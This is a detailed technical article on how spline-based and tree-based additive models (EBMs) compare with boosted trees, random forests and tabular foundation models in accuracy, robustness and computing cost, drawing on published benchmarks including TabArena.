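The Insurance result probably doesn't show which method predicts better. Only 5.97% of the cases are positive, so a model that always predicts negative has an error rate of 5.97%. The tuned trees had an error rate of 5.95%, and the splines' error rate was slightly above 5.97%.

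The CompAct dataset, which describes the state of multi-user computers, has a similar effect on linear regression's average score. Linear regression's error on CompAct was about three and a half times that of splines, and without this dataset its average would be 1.23 instead of 1.68. On Delta, a task of controlling the ailerons of an F-16, linear regression did as well as splines or trees.

Splines clearly beat trees only on the Music dataset. None of the tree-based additive models had an error below 9.42 on it, and even random forests, at 9.70, did worse than linear regression. The dataset has 90 features, and the best model of any kind improved on linear regression by only 6%. When the signal is that weak, flexible models have a lot of noise to fit, so the smoothness of splines is probably an advantage.

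### Bias and variance

To find out why trees usually did better, Lou and colleagues split the error on the numerical datasets into bias and variance. They set aside 20% of each dataset for testing and fitted every method to each of ten training samples drawn from the rest. Each sample contained 64% of the full dataset. For a test case, the squared bias is the squared difference between the average of the ten predictions and the recorded outcome. The variance is the average squared difference between the predictions and that average.

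Here is the calculation for one case with an outcome of 10, with two invented predictions per method instead of ten:

| Method | Predictions | Average | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiff curve | 7 and 8 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Small trees | 8 and 11 | 9.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Large trees | 6 and 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The stiff curve gives nearly the same answer each time, but the answer is too low. The large trees are right on average and badly wrong each time. (Because the recorded outcomes contain noise, the measured bias does too, but the noise is the same for every method.)

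Splines had very low variance but underfitted some datasets, where their bias was higher. The best tree models had less bias and only a little more variance, but variance rose steeply with large trees. On CompAct, boosted trees without bagging had an RMSE of 2.68 with 2 leaves and 7.07 with 16, compared with 2.81 for splines. Bagging reduced the RMSE of the 16-leaf trees to 4.16, still well above that of splines. Lou and colleagues did not expect bagging to help splines, because they have so little variance to remove.

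Boosted trees are best kept to between two and four leaves each, with bagging to control the variance. Large trees overfit quickly, and on numerical outcomes this can make boosted trees much less accurate than splines instead of slightly more accurate. On yes-or-no outcomes, large trees did only slightly worse than small ones, with average errors of 0.98 for 16 leaves and 0.97 for 2.

Splines that underfit could be given more basis functions or a weaker penalty, and a later study suggests that this can work. Chang and colleagues ranked several additive models by bias on ten datasets, and splines with 50 basis functions per feature tied with the EBM. This is only indirect evidence, because the datasets were different, all the outcomes were yes-or-no, and the splines came from pyGAM instead of mgcv.

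### Later comparisons

Some later papers treat the advantage of boosted trees as settled. Nori and colleagues list bagging and boosting among the EBM's "major improvements over traditional GAMs", and *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) states that EBMs outperform traditional GAMs because their curves capture finer detail. Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, say only that trees "may achieve better predictive performance". The later head-to-head results support this more cautious claim.

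Chang and colleagues compared splines with EBMs without pairwise interactions. The EBM had the higher AUC on five datasets, splines on three, and they tied on two. On average, the best additive models differed by less than 0.2 points, where a perfect AUC is 100. The EBM's largest leads were on Adult, 93.0 against 92.0, and on a breast cancer dataset, 99.7 against 98.9. On credit card fraud, splines had the best AUC of any model, black boxes included, with 98.2 against 98.0 for the EBM. They were slightly ahead on MIMIC-III, a dataset on deaths in intensive care, with 81.4 against 81.2. These results are somewhat more convincing because Rich Caruana, an author of both the 2012 study and the EBM software, also worked on this one, so any bias would favour trees.

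The choice of spline software also affected the results. Chang's team found mgcv "really unstable" on the breast cancer data and on a dataset of telephone customers, possibly because the weights in its fitting algorithm, P-IRLS, approach zero when predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues (2022), who had built neither method, compared pyGAM's splines with the EBM on twelve datasets in *GAM(e) Changer or Not?*. They used mostly default settings but allowed the EBM ten pairwise terms. The F1 scores differed by at most 0.003 on predicting strokes, lost telephone customers and loan repayment, with splines ahead on the first two and level on the third. The EBM scored 0.01 higher on the Adult and airline satisfaction datasets, and 0.07 higher on predicting whether water is drinkable.

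The EBM predicted numerical outcomes far better than splines on four of five datasets, but the size of these gaps is misleading. For hourly bicycle rentals, the RMSE was 0.182 for splines and 0.060 for the EBM. Much of this gap probably comes from adding pairs, which halved the EBM's error in Koike's tests on bicycle rentals. For crime rates, the RMSE was 0.503 for splines, 0.311 for the EBM and 0.312 for linear regression. The splines would have matched linear regression with a strong enough penalty, so the penalty was almost certainly too weak. These results reflect pyGAM's default settings more than what splines can achieve.

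A newer comparison has a similar flaw. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) tuned both mgcv and the EBM, without pairs, on eleven datasets. On Concrete, the mean squared error was 113.0 for mgcv, 112.9 for linear regression and 28.2 for the EBM. The 2012 splines had an RMSE of 5.67 on the same data, or a mean squared error of about 32. The mgcv models also matched linear regression almost exactly on the training data, at 106.3 against 106.5, even though the concrete data contain sharply bent curves that any working spline can follow. The same happened on most of the other numerical datasets, so the spline fits must have failed somehow, and their scores should not count against splines.

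ParamBoost, a model proposed by Salvadé and Hillel, provides better evidence. It boosts trees whose leaves contain cubic polynomials instead of constants. In its smoothest form, each curve is a cubic spline. On 81,086 journeys in London, where the task is to predict whether people walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, this version had a cross-entropy loss (an error measure for predicted probabilities) of 0.6749. The loss was 0.6734 without the smoothness requirement and 0.677 for the EBM. On these data at least, requiring smooth curves made the predictions barely worse.

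The largest benchmarks do little to settle the question. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tuned seven additive models on twenty datasets, in 68,500 runs. Partly because of that study, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, chose the EBM and a neural-network model as their only additive models with curves, and tested them on 216 datasets. The EBM was among the best interpretable models for numerical outcomes, but there was no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes. The benchmark included no spline model, so it cannot show whether splines or boosted trees predict better. Dimitriadis and colleagues noticed the lack of large tests of splines and ran CoGA²M on 300 datasets. The full model ranked high, but a version without pairs did worse, so the high ranking is little evidence of how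 well the curves alone predict.

### Smooth relations and small samples

Splines should have their best chance when the true curves are smooth. The synthetic dataset of 2012 tests this with 10,000 rows generated from

y = x1 + x2² + √x3 + log(x4) + exp(x5) + 2·sin(x6) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Splines had an RMSE of 0.04 and the tuned bagged trees 0.03. Since both are far below the noise, the errors must be distances from the noise-free values. Trees with the wrong settings did worse, at 0.07 for bagged trees with 2 leaves and 0.33 for unbagged trees with 16. Smoothness of the true relation therefore gave splines no advantage over well-tuned trees, at least with 10,000 rows.

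A dataset with a smooth relation and only a few hundred rows would be a harder test for trees. The 2012 study excluded datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the small datasets common in research on splines, where smoothing might make up for the lack of data.

The few results on small real datasets are close. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024), which proposes a different kind of interpretable model, compares pyGAM's splines with EBMs without pairwise terms on four small datasets. Splines had the higher AUC on three, by 0.004 or 0.005, and the EBM had the higher AUC on the fourth, by 0.003. On heart disease data from 457 patients, Chang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.867 for splines and 0.855 for the EBM. Each test set held only about 69 patients, and the standard deviations were over 0.06, so this difference could easily be due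 to chance.

Logistic regression had the highest AUC on the heart data, 86.9. In tests by Zschech and colleagues, linear regression also predicted 649 students' grades and the prices of 205 cars about as well as the EBM did. On the cars it did better than splines, with an RMSE of 0.090 against 0.132. With a few hundred rows, it is worth checking whether splines or boosted trees improve on a linear model before choosing between them.

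## How much accuracy additive models give up to black-box models

Some researchers hold that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box on tabular data. In a 2019 paper on high-stakes decisions, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that simple classifiers often do as well as complex ones when the features are meaningful, and that people who can read their model find and fix errors in the data, which improves the next model. Nori, Caruana and the other developers of InterpretML make the narrower claim that the EBM "can be as accurate as many blackbox models".

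The opposing view is that additive models are measurably less accurate, and that the gap grows when features interact and when the black box is a good one. Some of the evidence comes from Caruana's own 2012 work with Lou, which found that random forests had lower average error than any single-feature model. In *FlagGAM*, Zhao and Welsch (2026) propose an additive model made of simple rules and accept that it is less flexible than tree-based predictors.

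The two sides often compare different models. An EBM with pairwise interactions is more flexible than one without, and an untuned random forest is easier to match than a tuned XGBoost. The choice of score also matters, since counting wins can make a tiny difference in AUC look large.

### The comparisons of 2019 and 2021

Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with four other models on five yes-or-no datasets, using default settings throughout. The table gives the AUCs.

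| Dataset | Rows | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telephone customers | 7,043 | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income | 32,561 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit card fraud | 284,807 | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

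The EBM has the best average, 0.933 against 0.924 for XGBoost. The whole lead comes from the heart disease data, which cover only 303 patients. Without that dataset, both models average 0.937. The table has no error bars, and the paper does not say whether the EBM included pairwise interactions.

LightGBM scored only 0.685 on the credit card fraud data, while logistic regression scored 0.979, so LightGBM's score is too low to be a fair result for boosted trees. Only 0.17% of the transactions are fraudulent, and LightGBM's default settings probably failed with so few positive cases.

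Two years later, Chang and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on ten datasets, averaging over five random splits. None of their additive models included pairwise interaction terms. One of the two black boxes was XGBoost with trees of depth 3, so each path through a tree could combine up to three features. The AUCs below are in percent.

| Dataset | EBM | XGBoost, depth 3 | Random forest | Logistic regression |
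|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 93.0 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 90.9 |
| Breast cancer | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Telephone customers | 84.4 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 84.3 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 74.3 | 74.5 | 67.4 | 72.7 |
| Credit card fraud | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.2 | 96.4 |
| Heart disease | 85.5 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| MIMIC-II (intensive care) | 83.4 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 79.3 |
| MIMIC-III (intensive care) | 81.2 | 82.0 | 80.7 | 78.5 |
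| Pneumonia | 85.3 | 84.8 | 84.5 | 83.7 |
| Support2 (hospital deaths) | 81.3 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| *Average* | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.3 |

The tie between the EBM and XGBoost is the best early evidence that a model built from single-feature terms can match a black box. The EBM's average lead over random forests is less solid, because it shrinks from 1.1 points to about 0.4 without COMPAS. On that six-feature dataset, the random forest did 5 points worse than logistic regression, probably because it was overfitting badly.

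The averages also obscure a real loss of accuracy on some of the medical data. On MIMIC-II, the random forest scored 86.0 and the EBM 83.4, with standard deviations below one point. No other additive model in the study scored above 83.5 on this dataset, so the additive form is probably what limits accuracy there. The better of the two black boxes also beat the EBM by 1.1 points on Support2 and 0.8 on MIMIC-III. On pneumonia, the EBM beat both black boxes, so predicting deaths does not always require interactions.

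### A tuned opponent

In a newer test, Zhao and Welsch compared the single-feature EBM, with pairs turned off, to a random forest of 500 trees and to XGBoost, whose depth, learning rate and number of trees they chose on validation data. They repeated every comparison on 1,000 random splits. The first six rows of the table are AUCs, where higher is better, and the last three are RMSEs, where lower is better.

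| Dataset | EBM, no pairs | Random forest | XGBoost, tuned | Linear or logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.836 |
| Breast cancer | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.865 |
| German credit | 0.792 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.758 |
| Adult income | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.928 | 0.903 |
| Bank marketing | 0.807 | 0.811 | 0.821 | 0.784 |
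| House prices, Ames | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.116 | 0.173 |
| House prices, California | 0.552 | 0.497 | 0.462 | 0.736 |
| Wine quality | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.652 | 0.748 |

The EBM did better than the random forest in five of nine comparisons, but worse than the tuned XGBoost in all nine. On the yes-or-no outcomes, its AUC averaged just over one point lower than XGBoost's, a gap about half the size of the EBM's gain over logistic regression. XGBoost's RMSE was lower than the EBM's by 3% on wine quality, 9% in Ames and 16% in California.

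The EBM appears to give up no accuracy to the random forest but some to XGBoost. The comparison with XGBoost is not quite fair, because the EBM ran with its default settings and XGBoost did not. Tuning the EBM might have recovered part of the difference.

### Benchmarks with many datasets

In 2024, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven additive models with five black boxes on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numerical outcomes. The black boxes were random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (another package for boosted trees) and two kinds of neural network. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe the additive models' accuracy as competitive, and Billa and colleagues call the study strong evidence against the presumed trade-off. Neither group says whether the additive models included terms for pairs of features, so it is unclear how readable the competitive models were. Billa and colleagues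 also object that studies of this kind rely on a narrow choice of datasets.

Their own benchmark is far larger, covering 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with yes-or-no outcomes from the public PMLB collection. They removed synthetic datasets because many come from exact physical formulas, which would favour models that can reproduce them. They tuned every method and scored it by four-fold cross-validation, which took more than 700,000 training runs. The EBMs probably included terms for pairs of features, since InterpretML includes them by default.

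The EBM shared its lead on numerical outcomes with symbolic regression, a method that searches for a short formula that fits the data. On yes-or-no outcomes, no stable ranking emerged, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help to predict which method would win. Billa and colleagues class all sixteen entries as interpretable, including linear models, small decision trees and nearest neighbours, so the benchmark does not measure how much accuracy the EBM gives up to a black box.

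Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CoGA²M, their sum of splines at several resolutions, with black boxes on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. They included every pair of features and did not tune the model. It came 11th of 29 methods on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on both two-class and multi-class outcomes. They describe this as the top third, although 11th of 29 is just outside it. On average, CoGA²M did only a little better than a basic neural network, but so did the leading black boxes, including LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost.

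With 30 features, a model that includes every pair has 435 heat maps, one for each pair. The result is good evidence that a sum of one- and two-feature functions can predict about as well as a black box, but much weaker evidence that a model small enough to read can do so.

### TabArena

The most demanding comparison comes from TabArena, a public leaderboard whose maintainers keep adding new methods. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. Each dataset had to contain real tabular data collected for a real prediction task, have 500 to 250,000 training rows, and suit a task for which a random split into training and test data makes sense. Only 39 of the 300 datasets in the TALENT collection met these criteria.

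The benchmark tests every tunable model with its default settings and 200 random alternatives, scoring each by eight-fold cross-validation. The leaderboard lists up to three versions of a model: the default, the one with the best settings, and an ensemble that combines predictions from many settings, using a technique Caruana helped develop in 2004. The scores are AUC for yes-or-no outcomes, log-loss for outcomes with more than two classes, and RMSE for numeric outcomes. Several of the benchmark's developers work on models that compete with the EBM, but the EBM's own developers supplied the range of settings to search, so poor tuning probably didn't hold it back.

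TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win means a better score on the same test data. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss. The scale has no natural zero, so the maintainers fix the default random forest at 1,000.

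An Elo gap measures how often one method beats another, not by how much. If model A had an AUC of 0.851 on every dataset and model B had 0.850, A would win every time and be rated far higher, although hardly any user would notice the difference. Ratings also depend on which other methods are in the pool, so they are comparable only within a single version of the leaderboard.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a report on a newer black-box model, includes a full set of tables from October 2026. The tuned and ensembled EBM ranked 58th of 99 entries. The table below gives the Elo ratings of the familiar models.

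| Model | Default, all 51 datasets | Ensembled, all 51 | Ensembled, 38 classification | Ensembled, 13 numerical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 | 1,365 | 1,444 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,520 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 |
| Linear or logistic | 861 | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

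With default settings, the EBM is level with LightGBM and XGBoost, which agrees with the 2019 comparison, where all models used their defaults. But tuning and ensembling add 226 points to LightGBM's rating and only 62 to the EBM's. The EBM's defaults may already be close to its best settings, or the restriction to small terms may leave little for tuning to improve. A team that tunes carefully will probably see a trade-off, though one that trains each model once with default settings may not.

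The ensembled LightGBM leads the ensembled EBM by 156 rating points, so it should win about 71% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals of the two ratings do not overlap. The gap is much larger for numerical outcomes, where LightGBM should win 89% of the time, than for classification, where it should win 66%. The EBM's rating for numerical outcomes is very uncertain because it rests on only 13 datasets, and its confidence interval extends 190 points below the estimate. On those datasets, even the ensembled random forest is rated slightly higher than the EBM.

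These EBMs probably included pairs of features too. If so, they trail tuned boosted trees even with pairs, and a model using only single-feature terms would presumably do worse. The ensembled version is also harder to read than an ordinary EBM. For yes-or-no outcomes, averaging the probabilities from several EBMs gives a model that is no longer exactly additive in log-odds. The tuned EBM without an ensemble, rated 1,220, is a better guide to how well a readable model can perform.

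Cheng and colleagues also report improvability, the average gap between a method's error and the lowest error any method achieved on the same dataset. It is 20.6% for the ensembled EBM, 17.1% for LightGBM and 28.0% for the default random forest. By this measure the EBM is only slightly less accurate than LightGBM on average, though LightGBM does better most of the time. The difference is larger for numerical outcomes, where improvability is 16.4% for the EBM and 10.6% for LightGBM.

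### Tabular foundation models

Pretrained neural networks like TabPFN, known as tabular foundation models, have replaced boosted trees as the strongest black boxes and now hold the top places on TabArena. In the October table, the best of them, Kumo-Tabular, had a rating of 1,957 without any tuning, 703 points above the ensembled EBM. That gap corresponds to an expected win rate of 98%. Kumo-Tabular's improvability was 4.4%, so its lead is large in margin as well as in win rate.

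The leaderboard changes quickly. By 16 November 2026 it had 109 entries, and *Seldon TFM family* (Neuralk-AI Research Team, 2026) reports that a new version of a foundation model called LimiX-2 had overtaken Kumo-Tabular.

This weakens the claim that there is no trade-off, at least as a general claim about tabular data. Nori and colleagues wrote that the EBM was comparable with the state of the art, and they named random forests and XGBoost. The EBM still beats random forests on TabArena overall, and with default settings it still matches XGBoost, but the most accurate models available are now well ahead of all three. However, a foundation model has no curves to plot, and explaining one of its predictions requires a separate method, with the drawbacks that such methods have.

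### What makes the gap small or large

The size of the gap depends on how much of the outcome comes from interactions, how noisy the outcome is and how much data there is. For a numerical outcome, a rough accounting makes this precise. Let N be the variance of the noise, which no model can predict, and let I be the variance of the interactions that the additive model cannot express. Let V be the error that comes from having to estimate a model from limited data. The expected squared errors are then

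additive model: N + I + V_additive

black box: N + V_black box

assuming that the black box is flexible enough to represent the interactions. The black box is more accurate only if I is larger than V_black box − V_additive, the extra estimation error that its flexibility brings. More data reduces V for both models but leaves I unchanged, so the gap tends to grow with the size of the dataset.

Noise adds equally to both models' squared errors, so the difference between them stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the total. Suppose I is 0.1 and there is enough data to make V negligible. If N is also 0.1, the RMSE is 0.447 for the additive model and 0.316 for the black box, which is 29% lower. If N is 1, the RMSEs are 1.049 and 1.000, a difference of less than 5%. If there are only a few hundred rows and the black box has 0.15 more estimation error than the additive model, the additive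 model is more accurate, because it loses only 0.1 by leaving out the interactions.

Zhao and Welsch's results fit this pattern. On wine quality, the EBM explained 42% of the variance and XGBoost 46%, so XGBoost's squared error was only 7% lower. On Californian house prices, the EBM explained 77% and XGBoost 84%, so XGBoost's squared error was about 30% lower.

California is also a clear case of a loss due to interactions. The features include latitude and longitude, and a separate curve for each cannot mark out a single expensive neighbourhood, although a heat map of the two can. In Koike's experiments on the same data, an EBM without pairs had almost the same RMSE, 0.550, and one with pairs matched XGBoost's 0.462. The random splits were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but pairs seem to recover most or all of the loss on this dataset.

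Pairwise terms cannot capture interactions among three or more features. In simulations by Hu and colleagues with uncorrelated features, an EBM with pairwise terms was more accurate than XGBoost when all the true interactions were pairwise, and less accurate when some involved three features. MIMIC-II may contain pairwise interactions, three-way interactions, or both. Chang and colleagues did not fit models with pairwise terms, so their results cannot show whether it does.

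There are further reasons for a small gap when the outcome is yes-or-no. A single outcome carries little information about the underlying probability. A patient with a 30% risk either dies or survives, and either result is also consistent with a risk of 20% or 40%. Interactions are therefore hard to estimate unless the data contain many positive cases. The credit card data have 284,807 rows but only about 480 frauds, which may be why additive models do so well on them. In addition, an interaction that changes the size of patients' risks without changing their order has no effect on the AUC. A bank that sets prices from predicted probabilities could still lose money if its model misses such an interaction, so it should compare log-loss as well.

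When the AUC is already close to 1, as on the breast cancer data, there is little room for any model to be better.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

All of these benchmarks test models on cases that resemble the training data. In practice, models are often applied to cases that don't. An additive model could have an advantage on those cases because it can combine the effects it learned separately for each feature. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this by comparing LightGBM with a CoGA²M model that included all feature pairs.

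They took datasets with numerical features and outcomes and searched each one for a connected region that was hard to predict from the rest of the data. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly altered the region to increase the error of a simple model trained on the data outside it. This model was usually nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar training cases. The cases inside the region became the test set. This produced usable regions for 40 datasets.

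Dimitriadis and colleagues measured accuracy with R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. For each model, they computed how far R² fell between an ordinary test set and the removed regions. On the concrete data, for instance, it fell by 0.19 for CoGA²M and by 0.46 for LightGBM.

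The final comparison used 22 of the 40 datasets, leaving out those on which both models failed or both did very well, including 13 where neither model had a positive R² in the removed regions. CoGA²M's R² fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22, and by 0.25 less on average. A bootstrap test, which recomputes the average on many random resamples of the datasets, gave a p-value of 0.006. Much of the average comes from two datasets, laptop prices and a set of US Treasury data, on which LightGBM's R² fell by 2.7 and 1.3. The median difference is 0.12, which is still a useful advantage.

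An EBM probably would not share this advantage because, like LightGBM, it consists of trees, which cannot continue a trend into a region without data as a spline can. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of smooth curves from that of limiting a model to pairs of features. The smooth model did worse in some cases. On one dataset, where the task was to correct weather forecasts, R² fell by 0.87 for CoGA²M and 0.20 for LightGBM.

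Zhao and Welsch tested a milder problem on the EBM itself. They randomly deleted half of the entries in the test data for three yes-or-no datasets, without retraining the models. The AUC fell by an average of 0.052 for the single-feature EBM, 0.056 for XGBoost and 0.109 for the random forest. When they instead added noise to half of the numerical entries, the average drops were 0.029, 0.036 and 0.055, in the same order. XGBoost still had the highest average AUC, but its lead over the EBM shrank from about 0.011 on clean data to 0.007 with missing entries and 0.004 with noisy ones.

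## What training and prediction cost

An EBM usually takes longer to train than a LightGBM or XGBoost model, but it predicts faster. Training takes a very large number of small steps, but the finished model is just a set of lookup tables. Spline software does fewer, larger matrix calculations, so its computing time grows differently.

### The work in boosting

Each step of cyclic boosting fits a small tree to one feature in one bag. With N training cases and b bins, it takes one reading of the cases and one search through the bins, so the work is roughly proportional to N + b. The total for the whole fit is proportional to

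passes × features × bags × (N + b)

Training with 5,000 passes, 30 features and 100 bags takes 15 million steps. With 10,000 cases and 1,024 bins, each step handles about 11,000 items, for a total of about 165 billion. The training time also depends on the hardware and on how well the code uses it.

Ordinary boosted trees learn more from each reading of the data. To choose the splits at one level of a tree, the software reads every case's value for every feature, which is about as much reading as one full pass of cyclic boosting. 5,000 passes therefore take as much reading as about 830 six-level trees, and the bags multiply that amount by 100. Nori and colleagues say that keeping the terms additive requires the extra training, and call the EBM "somewhat slower than similar methods".

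The number of bags matters most, because the numbers of inner and outer bags are multiplied together. Chang and colleagues trained their EBMs with 100 inner bags, 100 outer bags and at most 30,000 passes, which allows up to 300 million trees per feature. With today's default of 14 outer bags and no inner bags, each pass trains 14 trees per feature instead of 10,000.

Pairs can cost more than the single-feature curves. A model with 30 features and three pairs per feature has 90 heat maps to fit, and each step has to search a grid of up to 64 × 64 cells. With 10,000 cases, a pass over the pairs therefore takes nearly four times as much work as a pass over the features. (Choosing the pairs with FAST adds little to this.)

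### The work in spline fitting

For splines, the matrix X has q = 1 + p(K − 1) columns, where p is the number of features and K is the number of basis functions per feature. Computing XᵀX for n cases takes about n·q² multiplications, and solving for the weights takes a number proportional to q³.

For a numerical outcome, the software can compute XᵀX once and then only solve the equations again for each trial value of the smoothing parameters λ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the case weights change in every round of P-IRLS, so the software must recompute the weighted version of XᵀX in each round. If it runs P-IRLS to convergence for every trial λ, it computes this large product in every round of every trial.

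The next table shows the effect of K for 30 features and 100,000 cases.

| Basis functions per feature | Columns in X | Multiplications for one XᵀX |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 271 | 7.3 billion |
| 50 | 1,471 | 216 billion |

Using five times as many basis functions takes about 29 times as much computation. B-splines can reduce this because most entries in their tables are zero and software can skip them.

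This growth helps explain why Chang and colleagues found more than 50 knots "intractable" on their larger datasets. Their largest has 284,807 rows and 30 features, so with 50 basis functions per feature the full matrix would take about 3.4 GB. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the problem as instability in the fit, so time and memory may not have been the only obstacles.

### Observations from 2012

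Lou and colleagues described how splines and trees compared in speed but published no timings. Splines fitted by penalized least squares or P-IRLS were very fast on small datasets, but slower than boosted trees without bagging on larger ones. Bagged trees, with 100 trees in each bag, were much slower than either. Backfitting was the slowest method because it refits every curve from scratch in each cycle.

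The operation counts above may explain why splines fell behind. Both methods' work grows in proportion to the number of rows, so more rows alone should not change which is faster. But the work in a boosting pass grows in proportion to the number of features, while the work in a spline fit grows with the square of that number. With ten basis functions per feature, computing XᵀX once takes as many operations as about 670 boosting passes for 8 features and about 7,300 for 90 features. The two largest datasets, with 50,000 rows each, also had about 80 and 90 features. A multiplication inside a large matrix product is much faster than a step in a tree search, so these ratios show only how the balance shifts as features are added.

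The bagged trees needed a lot of computation to reach their accuracy. Lou and colleagues' stopping rule requires five trial runs, each on four-fifths of the training data, and a final run on all of it, which together amount to five full fits. They used five-fold instead of ten-fold cross-validation because some of the experiments took so much computation.

### Training times on TabArena

Erickson and colleagues recorded times for every model in the first version of TabArena, published in June 2025. The table gives median times across datasets, in seconds per 1,000 rows. They ran all of these models on cloud machines with eight Intel Xeon cores and 32 GB of memory.

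| Model | Training, default | Training, tuned | Prediction, default | Prediction, tuned | Prediction, ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 4.67 | 1,332 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| LightGBM | 1.96 | 417 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| XGBoost | 1.94 | 693 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| CatBoost | 6.83 | 1,658 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 373 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Linear or logistic | 1.52 | 47 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

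With default settings, the EBM took 2.4 times as long to train as LightGBM or XGBoost, but about two-thirds as long as CatBoost.

The tuned figures cover the whole search. TabArena tries 201 configurations with eight folds each, so it trains 1,608 models per training set. An average EBM configuration takes 6.6 seconds (1,332 seconds divided by 201), about 1.4 times as long as the default. The search includes learning rates as low as 0.0025. Lower rates require more passes, and a model at 0.0025 needs about six times as many as one at the current default of 0.015.

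For an EBM, this search took 285 times as long as a default run and gained only 34 Elo points. Anyone short of computing time can reasonably use the defaults instead.

Even the default times cover eight models, because they include cross-validation. Dividing by eight does not give the time for one model, since the framework can train them in parallel. Erickson and colleagues meant to stop any configuration after an hour, but the limit did not work for EBMs. Fewer than 1% of configurations ran that long, so the effect on a median should be small.

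The number of bags is a larger complication. TabArena builds its models on the machine-learning framework AutoGluon. AutoGluon has included code for EBMs since version 1.5.0, and that code sets the number of outer bags to one because the cross-validation folds already act as bags. If the June 2025 runs also used one outer bag, 4.67 seconds is the time for eight single-bag models, whereas a user who trains one EBM with the EBM package's defaults fits 14 bags.

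The figures are also a poor basis for estimating the time on a large dataset. Multiplying 4.67 seconds by 100 gives about eight minutes for 100,000 rows, but most of TabArena's datasets have fewer than 10,000 training rows, and fixed start-up time is a larger share of the total on those. The number of features and the number of passes before early stopping also vary between datasets.

### Why prediction is fast

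To predict for a new case, an EBM finds the bin for each feature and adds up the heights of the curves at those bins. Binary search finds one of 1,024 bins in about ten comparisons, so a model with 30 features makes about 300 comparisons and 30 additions, however many trees went into its curves. Each pairwise term adds a lookup.

An ordinary boosted model has to follow a path through every tree to make a prediction, which takes about 6,000 comparisons for 1,000 trees of six levels each. The software can't condense the trees into one table per feature because each path combines several features. Longer training with smaller steps slows this model's predictions but doesn't affect an EBM's prediction time. Bagging doesn't affect it either, because the software averages the bags' tables before anyone uses the model.

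On TabArena, the tuned EBM took 0.02 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with 0.33 for tuned LightGBM. No other tuned model was as fast. Each prediction averages the eight models from cross-validation, so a single EBM would presumably be faster. Tuned linear models took 0.07 seconds even though they do less arithmetic than an EBM, so differences of a few hundredths of a second may come from overhead rather than the models.

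The tables are small too. At eight bytes per value, thirty curves with 1,024 heights each take about 0.25 MB, and ninety heat maps of 64 × 64 cells take about 3 MB, so the pairs use nearly all the memory.

When a program asks for one prediction at a time, as a website or a hospital system might, preparing the input takes most of the time. Version 0.7.7 of the software, from March 2026, sped up prediction "especially for single samples", according to *github interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*. TabArena's measurements predate this change.

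Spline models should also predict quickly. At any value of a feature, only four cubic B-spline functions are non-zero, so each curve needs about four multiplications.

### The "interpretability tax"

Billa and colleagues timed the training of their sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that search for sparse structures or capture complex curves can take up to a hundred times as long to train as simpler ones, a difference they call the "interpretability tax". The clearest example is GOSDT, which searches for a provably optimal small decision tree. Its trees were much smaller than those from the usual algorithm, which picks one split at a time, but it took about a hundred times as long to train and was slightly less accurate.

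IGANN, an additive model whose curves come from neural networks, was the slowest method on yes-or-no outcomes, followed by GOSDT, the EBM and logistic regression. Nearest neighbours, ordinary decision trees and naive Bayes (a simple probability model that treats the features as independent) were much faster. IGANN was also the slowest on numerical outcomes, apart from symbolic regression, which Billa and colleagues deliberately let run until the 300-second limit.

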